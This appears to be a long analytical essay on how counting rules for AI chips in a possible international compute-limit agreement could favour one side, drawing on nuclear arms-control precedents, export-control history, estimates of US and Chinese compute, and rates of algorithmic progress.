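Conservative critics in Washington were sure that Russia had gained from New START's counting rules. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) cited a Russian news agency's report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under a limit of 1,550. New START had also dropped START I's maximum load for each aircraft, so a new Russian bomber would count as one warhead however many weapons it carried. The critics argued that even the launcher limits required cuts only from the United States. A Russian general had said that his country would withdraw no missile launcher with service life left, and the Russian press reported that Russia already had fewer missiles and bombers than the 700 allowed.

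Lewis replied that bomber rules are always silly and that critics should look at the launcher limit, which would force the United States to convert or eliminate about 100 missiles and bombers. Washington had wanted a much lower warhead limit, and Moscow would move on warheads only if Washington accepted a lower launcher limit, so the two limits had to be judged together. Lewis also credited Kingston Reif with a good defence of the bomber rule. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and that years of START I inspections had shown what those bombers could carry. A later update to the article said that any advantage went to the United States because it had more nuclear bombers. Ford's figures contradict this, but Lewis's list of 95 American bombers, which includes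 35 not assigned to combat units, supports it.

Who gains also depends on which capability is compared. Russia gained if the measure is the warheads each side had ready in 2010, but the United States gained if it is what each could deploy within months. Pifer thought the United States could return to more than 3,000 warheads, while Kristensen believed Russian missiles were already loaded nearly to capacity. If Russia stayed at 2,600, the bias would be about 0.82. The second measure also weakens Heritage's complaint about launchers. The launcher limit did constrain only the United States, but Kristensen expected Russia to have about 400 missiles and bombers by 2017, so an American force near 700 would keep far more room for extra warheads.

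### Two national chip fleets

A limit on AI chips could produce a similar dispute. In this illustration, country A has 1,000,000 H100s, and country B has twice as many chips, but weaker ones: 1,500,000 H20s and 500,000 Huawei 910Cs. The TPP count and the capability figures use the values from the earlier mixed fleet. The memory-weighted count gives equal weight to TPP and memory bandwidth, so an H20 counts as 0.67 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.86.

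| | Country A | Country B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.50 |
| Memory-weighted count | 1,000,000 | 1,435,000 | 0.70 |
| TPP count | 1,000,000 | 605,000 | 1.65 |
| Real capability: training | 1,000,000 | 605,000 | 1.65 |
| Real capability: whole requests | 1,000,000 | 1,095,000 | 0.91 |
| Real capability: writing text | 1,000,000 | 2,245,000 | 0.45 |

"Whole requests" means reading and writing equal amounts of text. Dividing each count ratio by each capability ratio gives the bias.

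| Rule | Training | Whole requests | Writing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 0.30 (A gains) | 0.55 (A gains) | 1.12 (B gains) |
| Memory-weighted count | 0.42 (A gains) | 0.76 (A gains) | 1.56 (B gains) |
| TPP count | 1.00 (neutral) | 1.81 (B gains) | 3.71 (B gains) |

If both countries expanded or cut their chip stocks to the same cap without changing their mix of chips, a cap on the number of chips would leave A with 3.3 times B's training capacity, while a cap on total TPP would let B generate 3.7 times as much text as A.

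TPP comes closest to neutral for training, the memory-weighted count for whole requests, and the chip count for writing text. But the order of the rules is the same in every column, with A always doing best under a chip count and B under a TPP count. This is because the use affects only the real ratio, which doesn't depend on the rule. Each government would therefore want the same rule whether it cared about training or inference, but the use would affect which government could claim that its preferred rule was fair.

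Even the neutral result depends on the chips' rated performance. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. If a 910C trains at 0.6 of an H100's speed instead of 0.76, counting by TPP overcounts B, and the bias for training becomes 0.87.

Planned upgrades could shift the balance further. If A replaced its H100s with Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, its chip count would stay at 1,000,000 but its training capacity would rise to the equivalent of 2,500,000 H100s. Unless B could buy similar chips, the bias for training would fall from 0.30 to 0.12.

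### What the United States and China hold

The real totals are uncertain, especially for China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the supply from four sources.

| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | about 1.97 million | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | about 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
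| Smuggled | about 380,000 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Rented in other countries | not estimated | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is confident of the 2.8 million total only to within an order of magnitude. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same figure by estimating how much computing Chinese models need. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second article describes its method as the less precise of the two and dependent on guesswork. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the public data on Chinese data-centre clusters as a lower bound.

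Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the trade or most of it. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were new and fast.

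Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a figure ChinaTalk also uses, which makes the US share about 14.4 million. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million in China's own territory, so the ratio is about 8 to 1. These figures are based on the chips' 8-bit speed and are in effect TPP counts.

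Other rules would give very different ratios. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China come from about 4.8 million chips. If the average American chip equalled one H100, counting chips would give a ratio of 3 to 1. The true average may be higher, which would shrink the counted American lead further. For writing text, China's 1.5 million H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s, instead of the 224,000 they count for under TPP. Correcting that alone raises the Chinese total to about 3.4 million and lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1, so a TPP count would understate China's relative position for this use by nearly half.

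But the uncertainty about holdings is at least as large. If China has access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, 14.4 million is 3 to 8 times as many before anyone chooses a rule. Negotiators could agree on a formula that is neutral for the estimated fleets and later find that the real fleets were different. Declaring chips by type, with inspections, would therefore help them judge the bias as well as enforce the limit.

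Estimates also age quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from new production in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The higher figure uses the speed of Nvidia's newest chips on 4-bit numbers and the lower one uses their speed on 8-bit numbers, so this choice more than doubles the projected lead.

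China's planned production would make the choice of rule more important. Epoch AI expects the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, to be 73 times as large for Nvidia as for Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as large in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. A count based on gigabytes would therefore show a gap of 11 to 1 in 2028, when the gap in computing speed would be about 100 to 1. Export policy could overturn any such forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million exported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

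### Chip makers and cloud companies

A binding limit on the number of chips would hurt the makers of weak chips. Alibaba's chip subsidiary has sold about 470,000 chips that together equal 70,500 H100s, or 0.15 each. Each one would use a whole unit of a buyer's allowance, so buyers would probably look for something faster. Google would gain, because its TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

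Nvidia would have reason to prefer TPP for its sales to China. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents under TPP. Under a memory-weighted rule, the same chips would use up far more of the allowance. American cloud companies might prefer that rule. The Institute for Progress warns that exports of H100s and H200s could let Chinese cloud companies win foreign customers from American ones. The American industry might therefore not agree on a single rule.

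Cloud companies have more at stake in whether a rented chip counts toward its owner's total or its renter's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. If each government divided its allowance among owners, the cloud companies would decide how much computing power the AI developers could have.

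A rule that counts chips by location would put China's total at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, leaving out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting by use would include those chips and raise the total to 2.8 million, but it would require cloud companies to report who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

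### Unequal numbers, quotas and sublimits

START I kept the overall limit equal and adjusted the counting rules beneath it. It counted each American cruise-missile bomber as ten warheads and each Soviet one as eight, because the Soviet aircraft could carry fewer. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be to score each country's chips so that both fleets had the same error ratio, or to give the countries different caps. In the illustration, a TPP count has a bias of 1.81 for whole requests, so setting A's cap at 1.81 times B's would restore the balance for whole requests but also let A do 1.81 times as much training as B. An unequal number can correct the balance for only one use at a time, and politicians would find an openly unequal cap difficult to defend at home.

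Quotas put a ceiling on the damage a discount can do. START I had one for bombers with long-range cruise missiles, though not for other nuclear bombers, which counted as one warhead each however many there were. Because the cruise-missile discount applied only to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft, each side could work out how many of the other's air-launched cruise missiles might escape the count:

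largest uncounted capability = quota × (real capability − counted capability) per item

For chips, the parties could set a quota under which the first 500,000 H20s count as 0.15 H100s each and any beyond that count as 1.2. The uncounted text-writing capacity would then be at most 500,000 × 1.05 = 525,000 H100s. With no quota, all of country B's 1.5 million H20s would count as 0.15 each, leaving the equivalent of 1,575,000 H100s uncounted.

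START I allowed 6,000 warheads, with sublimits of 4,900 for those on ballistic missiles and 1,540 for those on heavy ballistic missiles. The sublimits kept either side from filling all the room created by the bomber discount with missile warheads. New START had no sublimits, so Kristensen complained that "saved" warheads could move to missiles.

New START's launcher ceiling limited a second quantity that was easier to check. Chip negotiators could do the same by combining a TPP cap with a cap on the number of chips. With only a TPP cap of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, an owner could hold 6.7 million H20s and generate as much text as 8 million H100s. An additional limit of 2 million chips of any kind would reduce the maximum output to that of 2.4 million H100s. Inspectors wouldn't need better measurements, because they would already be counting the chips.

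Sublimits can also introduce bias. In the START talks, the ceiling on heavy missiles cut the Soviet force from 308 to 154 and required no cuts from the United States, which had no heavy missiles. The Soviets complained in an internal analysis that the American sublimits would destroy the structure of Soviet forces without touching the American structure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed, telling Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." A ceiling of 2 million chips would likewise let country A double its fleet but stop country B from adding any chips.

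Some weapons were left out of the count. The United States refused to limit cruise missiles on ships and submarines, so the parties settled for declaring each year how many nuclear ones they planned to deploy, up to 880 each, and neither side had a means of checking the other's declarations. An AI agreement could treat rented computing power the same way if governments could not agree on whose total it belonged to. That might save the agreement, but about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for China would then depend on unverified declarations.

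### Bias as the price of agreement

Several participants in the 2010 debate accepted bias as an ordinary drawback. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the United States was much better off with the one-warhead rule than with no treaty. Ford calculated that 60 American bombers could carry 1,136 weapons and count as 60. This didn't trouble him, because he thought that governments accept the limits they are already willing to live with, and he cared more about what a treaty revealed than about its totals. Lewis said that negotiators limit the missiles first and then use the bombers "to make the math work".

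The Soviet government signed START I even though its own analysts expected the treaty to leave the United States almost 1,000 warheads ahead, and Russia carried out the reductions. Russia stayed in the treaty even after the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the one event that Moscow had said might justify leaving. The bias in the treaty's counting rule later turned against the United States, and by 2009 the rule over-counted American warheads far more than Russian ones.

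SALT II is the best case for the opposing view. It counted a Soviet SS-18 with ten warheads and an American Minuteman III with three as one launcher each. During the 1970s, Paul Nitze warned that the SALT process was creating a "one-sided instability" because larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads. Reagan adopted the criticism and, as president, declined to submit the treaty to the Senate. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already stalled ratification, so the rule's bias was not the only reason the treaty was never ratified, but it gave opponents an argument that voters could follow.

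The Soviet government knew about START I's bias in advance and had received concessions in return, including the right to keep its mobile missiles. SALT II's critics, however, presented that treaty's imbalance as a mistake by their own side's negotiators. A chip agreement would be more open to that charge. Soviet analysts could work from known numbers of bombers, but estimates of China's computing power range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and a chip's real value depends on software that its owner can change. A government might sign a rule that looked fair and learn a year later that its rival had gained far more from it. Negotiators could reduce that risk by stating the expected bias openly, setting quotas that limit it, and agreeing on a date to recalculate it from declared holdings.

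## What new hardware and software do to a fixed count

Suppose two countries each own 100,000 H100s, the most that an agreement allows, and engineers publish a training method that gets the same results with a third of the computation. Each country can now train as if it had 300,000 H100s, so the cap is looser, but neither has gained on the other. Suppose instead that one country replaces its H100s with H200s, which have the same TPP and 43% more memory bandwidth. It still counts as having 100,000 chips, but it can now generate as much text as up to 143,000 H100s could. For that use, the rule's bias can fall from 1 to 0.7, in favour of the country that bought the new chips.

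Both cases are illustrations, as are all the calculations below that apply a limit to chips. If a better method appeared, negotiators could compensate by lowering the cap for everyone, but a new type of chip would need a new score.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Researchers usually measure better methods by how much less computation a developer needs each year to train a model of a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, each chip does the training work that g chips did a year earlier. Under a fixed cap, real training capability therefore doubles at regular intervals:

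months to double = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

| Yearly gain (g) | Months to double | What 100,000 H100s are worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 900,000 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 million |
| 16 | 3.0 | 25.6 million |

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how long a safety margin lasts. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parties need one year to detect and stop a forbidden run, their margin is a factor of four. Better training methods would eliminate that margin in 15 months if efficiency rose 3-fold each year, in nine months if it rose 6-fold, and in six months if it rose 16-fold. After that, the group could train in one year a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, even though inspectors had counted its chips correctly.

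### Where the three figures come from

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used a scaling law, an equation that predicts how many errors a language model makes from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learns from. They let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and estimated the rates of increase from models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, not later stages in which a model practises particular tasks.

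One of its authors later reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave the estimate a wider 95% interval, from 1.5 to 64, based on newer data. He also conceded a serious flaw in the 2024 model, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

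Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of software from that of computing power, they needed models that differed only in how much computation went into them, and found enough data on just three families, all made by Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. These gave the rise in ability for a given increase in computation, and the researchers credited software with whatever improvement remained:

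yearly gain = e^(yearly rise from software ÷ rise per unit of ln computation) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because the ratio is an exponent, a small error in the lower number greatly changes the result. The estimated yearly gain is a factor of 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1 to 50. At 1, a cap would never loosen, and at 50, what it allows would double in about two months.

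On the same scale, ability rises with the logarithm of computation, so a sixfold gain does not make a model six times as capable. The central estimate is that models would improve by about 0.3 points a year with computation fixed. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 0.55 points above its GPT-4.5, so at that rate developers under a frozen cap would take nearly two years to make a comparable advance.

The figure of 16 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the draft agreement. For each of a series of benchmark scores, he found the least computation any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold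 fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and one argued that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, inflated the trend. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, so the two models do not explain the result. He also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth of the training computation yet was more capable, which would be a fortyfold gain over a full year.

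### Catching up and moving ahead

The MIRI figure is higher partly because it measures what Scher calls catch-up, or how little computation developers need to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training computation. The small model's total does not include the computation used for the teacher.

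Which figure matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If existing models are already dangerous, catch-up matters because it determines how soon a small hidden group could copy one. If the danger lies in models more capable than any that exist, catch-up is a poor guide, since distillation can't take a developer beyond the best available teacher model. A ban on larger training runs would also stop the supply of better teachers.

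Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency, across all stages of training, improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, which it takes from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that estimates from different sources disagreed by an order of magnitude. Negotiators who wanted to lower a cap on a fixed timetable would have little basis for choosing the timetable. Within Epoch AI's interval alone, the effective value of a fixed cap could double every year or every two months.

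### Whether the gains would continue under a cap

All these estimates come from years when developers were also using more computation. If some methods work better at larger scales, part of the measured gain would disappear once the amount of hardware stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models. The 2024 estimate implied that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed individual innovations from a small model, the combined loss of efficiency was less than tenfold. They also compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the scales of 2023, they could account for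 a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, together they made up 88% of the gain.

On this evidence, a developer with a fixed number of chips would have improved much more slowly than the industry did. Epoch AI estimates that these results imply a gain of a factor of 2.23 a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP, a doubling time of about ten months. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data or in the later stages of training. Epoch AI notes that models became more capable over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

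Two papers from September 2026 discuss what a long freeze would do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which new methods help only if computing power also grows, so capabilities under a fixed limit eventually stop rising. It adds that developers might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that gains attributed to software in past estimates may have depended on increases in computing power.

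Progress could also speed up under a cap. Tadepalli modelled AI systems that do AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and found that progress accelerated without further hardware in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and for experiments, and either need could hold progress back. If progress did accelerate, g would grow over time and the doubling formula would overstate how long a cap lasts. Nobody has measured the rate under an actual freeze, but for a first agreement a gain of 2 or 3 a year is easier to defend than 16, because the higher figure depends on conditions that a cap would remove.

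### Hardware changes that TPP does not register

TPP rises with a chip's arithmetic speed, but other improvements can leave it unchanged.

For example, a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long keeps the same TPP, but a developer that learns to train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can nearly double its output on chips it already owns. In Liu's measurements, described earlier, a cluster of H20s reached 89% of the peak 8-bit rate. That is about 263 trillion operations per second per chip, or 1.8 times the peak 16-bit rate. TPP rises only if the manufacturer more than doubles the speed when it halves the length. If 4-bit arithmetic ran three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, TPP would rise by 50% and the speed by 200%.

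TPP also leaves out memory. Liu measured a memory bandwidth on the same H20s close to the H100's full rating, although an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by TPP. The draft agreement's memory limit would account for some upgrades of this kind, because an owner could keep 16 H100s unmonitored but only nine H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Nine H200s could generate about as much text as 13 H100s.

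Faster links between chips matter most in large training runs. Zuo and colleagues measured Huawei's 384-chip system and found that links between servers are almost as fast as links within them. The same chips connected through an ordinary network would have had the same TPP but been much less useful for training.

Finally, software can link chips that are far apart. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. Training on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is six times the level at which the draft agreement would require approval, but inspectors would have no reason to visit any of the servers, because each held eight H100s, half of what the draft would allow in an unmonitored group.

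*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists possible responses to training of this kind. The parties could limit the memory of unmonitored groups or make the groups smaller, which would mean finding and inspecting more of them. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic that a shared training run produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

A combined score that includes memory and links between chips would reflect improvements to either in new chips, but not the use of shorter number formats or better software. Inspectors who measured performance directly could also account for shorter number formats, as long as they repeated the tests. Neither method would detect 14 small groups in different countries training the same model.

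### Whether both sides get the better methods

A better method loosens the cap equally only if both sides know about it. Developers publish some methods and keep others secret, and a secret method changes the bias of a rule just as a new chip does. If one side learns each method some months after the other, then under equal caps:

leader's advantage = g^(months of delay ÷ 12)

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That gap reflects chips as well as methods, so it can serve as an upper estimate of the delay. With a threefold yearly gain, a six-month delay would give the leader 1.7 times its rival's training capability from the same number of chips. The advantage would be 2.4 times with a sixfold yearly gain and 4 times with a sixteenfold gain. The fourfold advantage is larger than any bias for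 training in the earlier example of two national fleets.

The delay may be shorter in practice. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training computation and possibly distillation. A government that wanted to keep its lead could make distillation harder by restricting access to its best models.

Even published methods may help one side more than the other. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if gains grow with scale, developers with more computing power benefit most from the same innovation. In their small experiments, using 30 times as much computation made the switch to transformers four times as valuable. This advantage would disappear if both sides had the same cap, but it would grow if their caps were unequal.

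Inspectors could do little about any of this. They can use a chip's model number to look up its score in a list, but a training method may exist only in a company's code. To score the method, inspectors would have to see the code, and they could then leave knowing how the method works.

### Smaller runs are easier to hide

As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, so does the number of chips that a violator has to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips under supervision, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes impossible first.

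Inspectors inside a monitored building can watch every chip separately, so they can detect even small violations. As a last resort, they can have the power cut. New chips come from a few factories, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced designs. A secret factory would become more practical if violators needed fewer or simpler chips, but it would still be larger than the data centre it supplied. Hidden chips are harder to find when the site is smaller, because it looks more like everything around it.

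| Hidden H100s | Power (megawatts) | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The estimates in the table, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, cover only buildings known to be data centres. Investigators with only electricity records would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial customers that use about as much power as 100 H100s.

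Under the doubling formula, a forbidden run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,000 after roughly 25 months with a threefold yearly gain, 15 months with a sixfold gain, and 10 months with a sixteenfold gain. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.23 a year, the same drop would take almost three years. Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but might miss sites with 1,000. If gains depend on scale, satellite search would stay practical for longer, because small sites would benefit least from new methods.

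### Limiting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research for this reason. They assume a threefold gain each year and calculate that the smallest cluster the parties need to monitor would shrink by the same factor. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip after two and a half years, or after 11 months at Scher's later estimate of a twentyfold gain. The parties would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

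They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump might come with little warning, and entirely different ways of building AI might need far fewer chips.

Research limits would work by reducing g, the yearly gain. If they lowered it from a factor of 3 to 1.2, a fixed cap would take almost four years to double in value instead of under eight months. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a discovery.

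Verification would rely mainly on people. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills. Governments could therefore interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and that governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. The approach would be much weaker if AI systems could do the research themselves.

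These research limits would also be far more intrusive than anything in New START, whose inspectors did not interview weapons designers about their ideas. Governments might accept a loose chip count because it reveals little, then reject the limits needed to keep it useful.

### Why improvements in missile accuracy did less damage

Arms treaties also kept their counting rules fixed while weapons improved. A warhead counted as one whether it landed 400 metres from its target or 100. Article V of New START expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their weapons. The treaties survived these improvements, so a fixed chip count might survive better software.

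More accurate warheads do change the balance. Analysts commonly estimate the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo as:

chance = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ typical miss distance)²)

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within the lethal radius, and half of all warheads land within the typical miss distance. If the two distances are equal, 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 silos destroy about 500. Halving the miss distance raises the number destroyed to about 940, and halving it again raises the number to nearly 1,000. American missiles were becoming more accurate during the START talks, as Cameron's history of them describes.

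But better accuracy could not have more than doubled the damage in this example, because one warhead can destroy at most one silo. The warhead count was still meaningful because it limited the number of targets. Better accuracy also did not help find submarines at sea, which could retaliate whatever happened to the silos.

Better training methods have no known ceiling of this kind. START I was in force for 15 years, long enough for its counting error to change direction. Over 15 years, even a twofold yearly gain would let each chip do the training work that took about 33,000 chips at the start. That number overstates the change in the models, because their ability rises with the logarithm of computation. But on the benchmark scale described earlier, the improvement would still be about three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

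Rivals could also watch missiles improve, because each side had to test its missiles in flight, and START I required both to broadcast the measurements from those tests. Crews then installed new guidance systems gradually across the force. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a new training method indoors and use it on all its chips within days, so a rival might learn of the change only from the finished model, if the developer releases it.

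The argument that chips are harder to limit than weapons depends on software continuing to improve under a cap. It would be much weaker if larger experiments confirmed that most progress requires more computing power, because freezing the hardware would then slow the software too. The argument also depends on what the parties fear. Two governments worried only about falling behind each other could accept a cap that loosened every year, as long as new methods reached both of them quickly. Governments that feared any dangerous model, whoever trained it, would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research.

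## Chips designed to fit the rule, and how the rule is revised

A counting rule influences what engineers build. If it counts an item as more capable than it is, the owner has a reason to add the missing capability, which already counts against the allowance. If it leaves out a feature, designers can improve that feature without raising the total.

In 1982, Lowenthal warned about over-counting under a rule that would count each missile at the largest number of warheads it had carried in a test. Because a missile would count as fully loaded whatever it carried, its owner would have an incentive to load it fully. The United States could have put four more warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, 2,200 in all, without raising its counted total. The rule would also reward testing a missile with fewer warheads than it could hold. Lowenthal expected the M-X, an American missile then in development,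 to have room for 12 warheads but to be tested with ten, so it would have counted as ten.

Owners do not always respond to the incentive a counting rule creates. START I counted every Trident missile as carrying eight warheads, but the US Navy removed some anyway because the United States no longer wanted so many.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons of "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Britain, whose ships had to cover a worldwide empire, did not want to give up guns or armour to carry more oil. The battleship HMS Nelson, which Britain began building that year, had all nine main guns in front of the bridge. This unusual layout saved counted weight by shortening the part of the hull that needed thick armour. The designers had no similar reason to save oil,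 which the treaty did not count. Nelson weighed roughly 33,300 tons by the treaty's measure and 37,800 fully loaded, an error ratio of about 1.1.

That exclusion did little harm because extra oil lets a battleship sail further but does not give it more guns. Chip designers have found more valuable things to exclude from the count.

### An earlier measure of computers

The United States had to replace a measure of computing power long before it controlled AI chips. From the early 1990s it rated computers for export by Composite Theoretical Performance, a formula for peak speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary processors kept overtaking limits meant for supercomputers, so presidents kept raising the limits. For one group of countries, the limit rose from 28,000 to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. For a time, the law required a 180-day wait before each increase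 so that Congress could consider it.

The formula also worked badly for machines that buyers assembled from many cheap processors. In 2006, after about 15 years of use, the United States replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts operations on 64-bit numbers and gives extra weight to processors designed for scientific work. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, had agreed on the change in December 2005.

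The new measure was a poor guide to AI chips, which mostly compute with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Regulators did not introduce a score suited to them until 2022.

### The A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, issued its first rule for AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

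- its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800
- its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions for needing a licence, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia had to reduce only one of these to avoid the requirement, and most customers would rather lose link speed than arithmetic speed. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. According to IFP, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

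BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips outside the first rule could be nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, the new rule dropped link speed and used performance density instead:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

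The rule also gave TPP its name and a fixed method of calculation, because companies had complained that the old score could be calculated in several ways.

The performance density threshold prevents a designer from escaping the rule by making chips smaller. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia divided that design into eight small chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below the main threshold of 4,800, and a buyer could connect the eight to recover much of the original performance. But each would still have a density of 19.4, and the new rule controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. To escape, a designer would have to spread the same arithmetic over much more silicon, which is expensive.

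### The H20

Nvidia accepted that expense with the H20, which uses a die as large as the H100's with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Its density is therefore only 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The table compares the H20 with the four conditions in the 2023 rule, any one of which would have made it subject to export controls.
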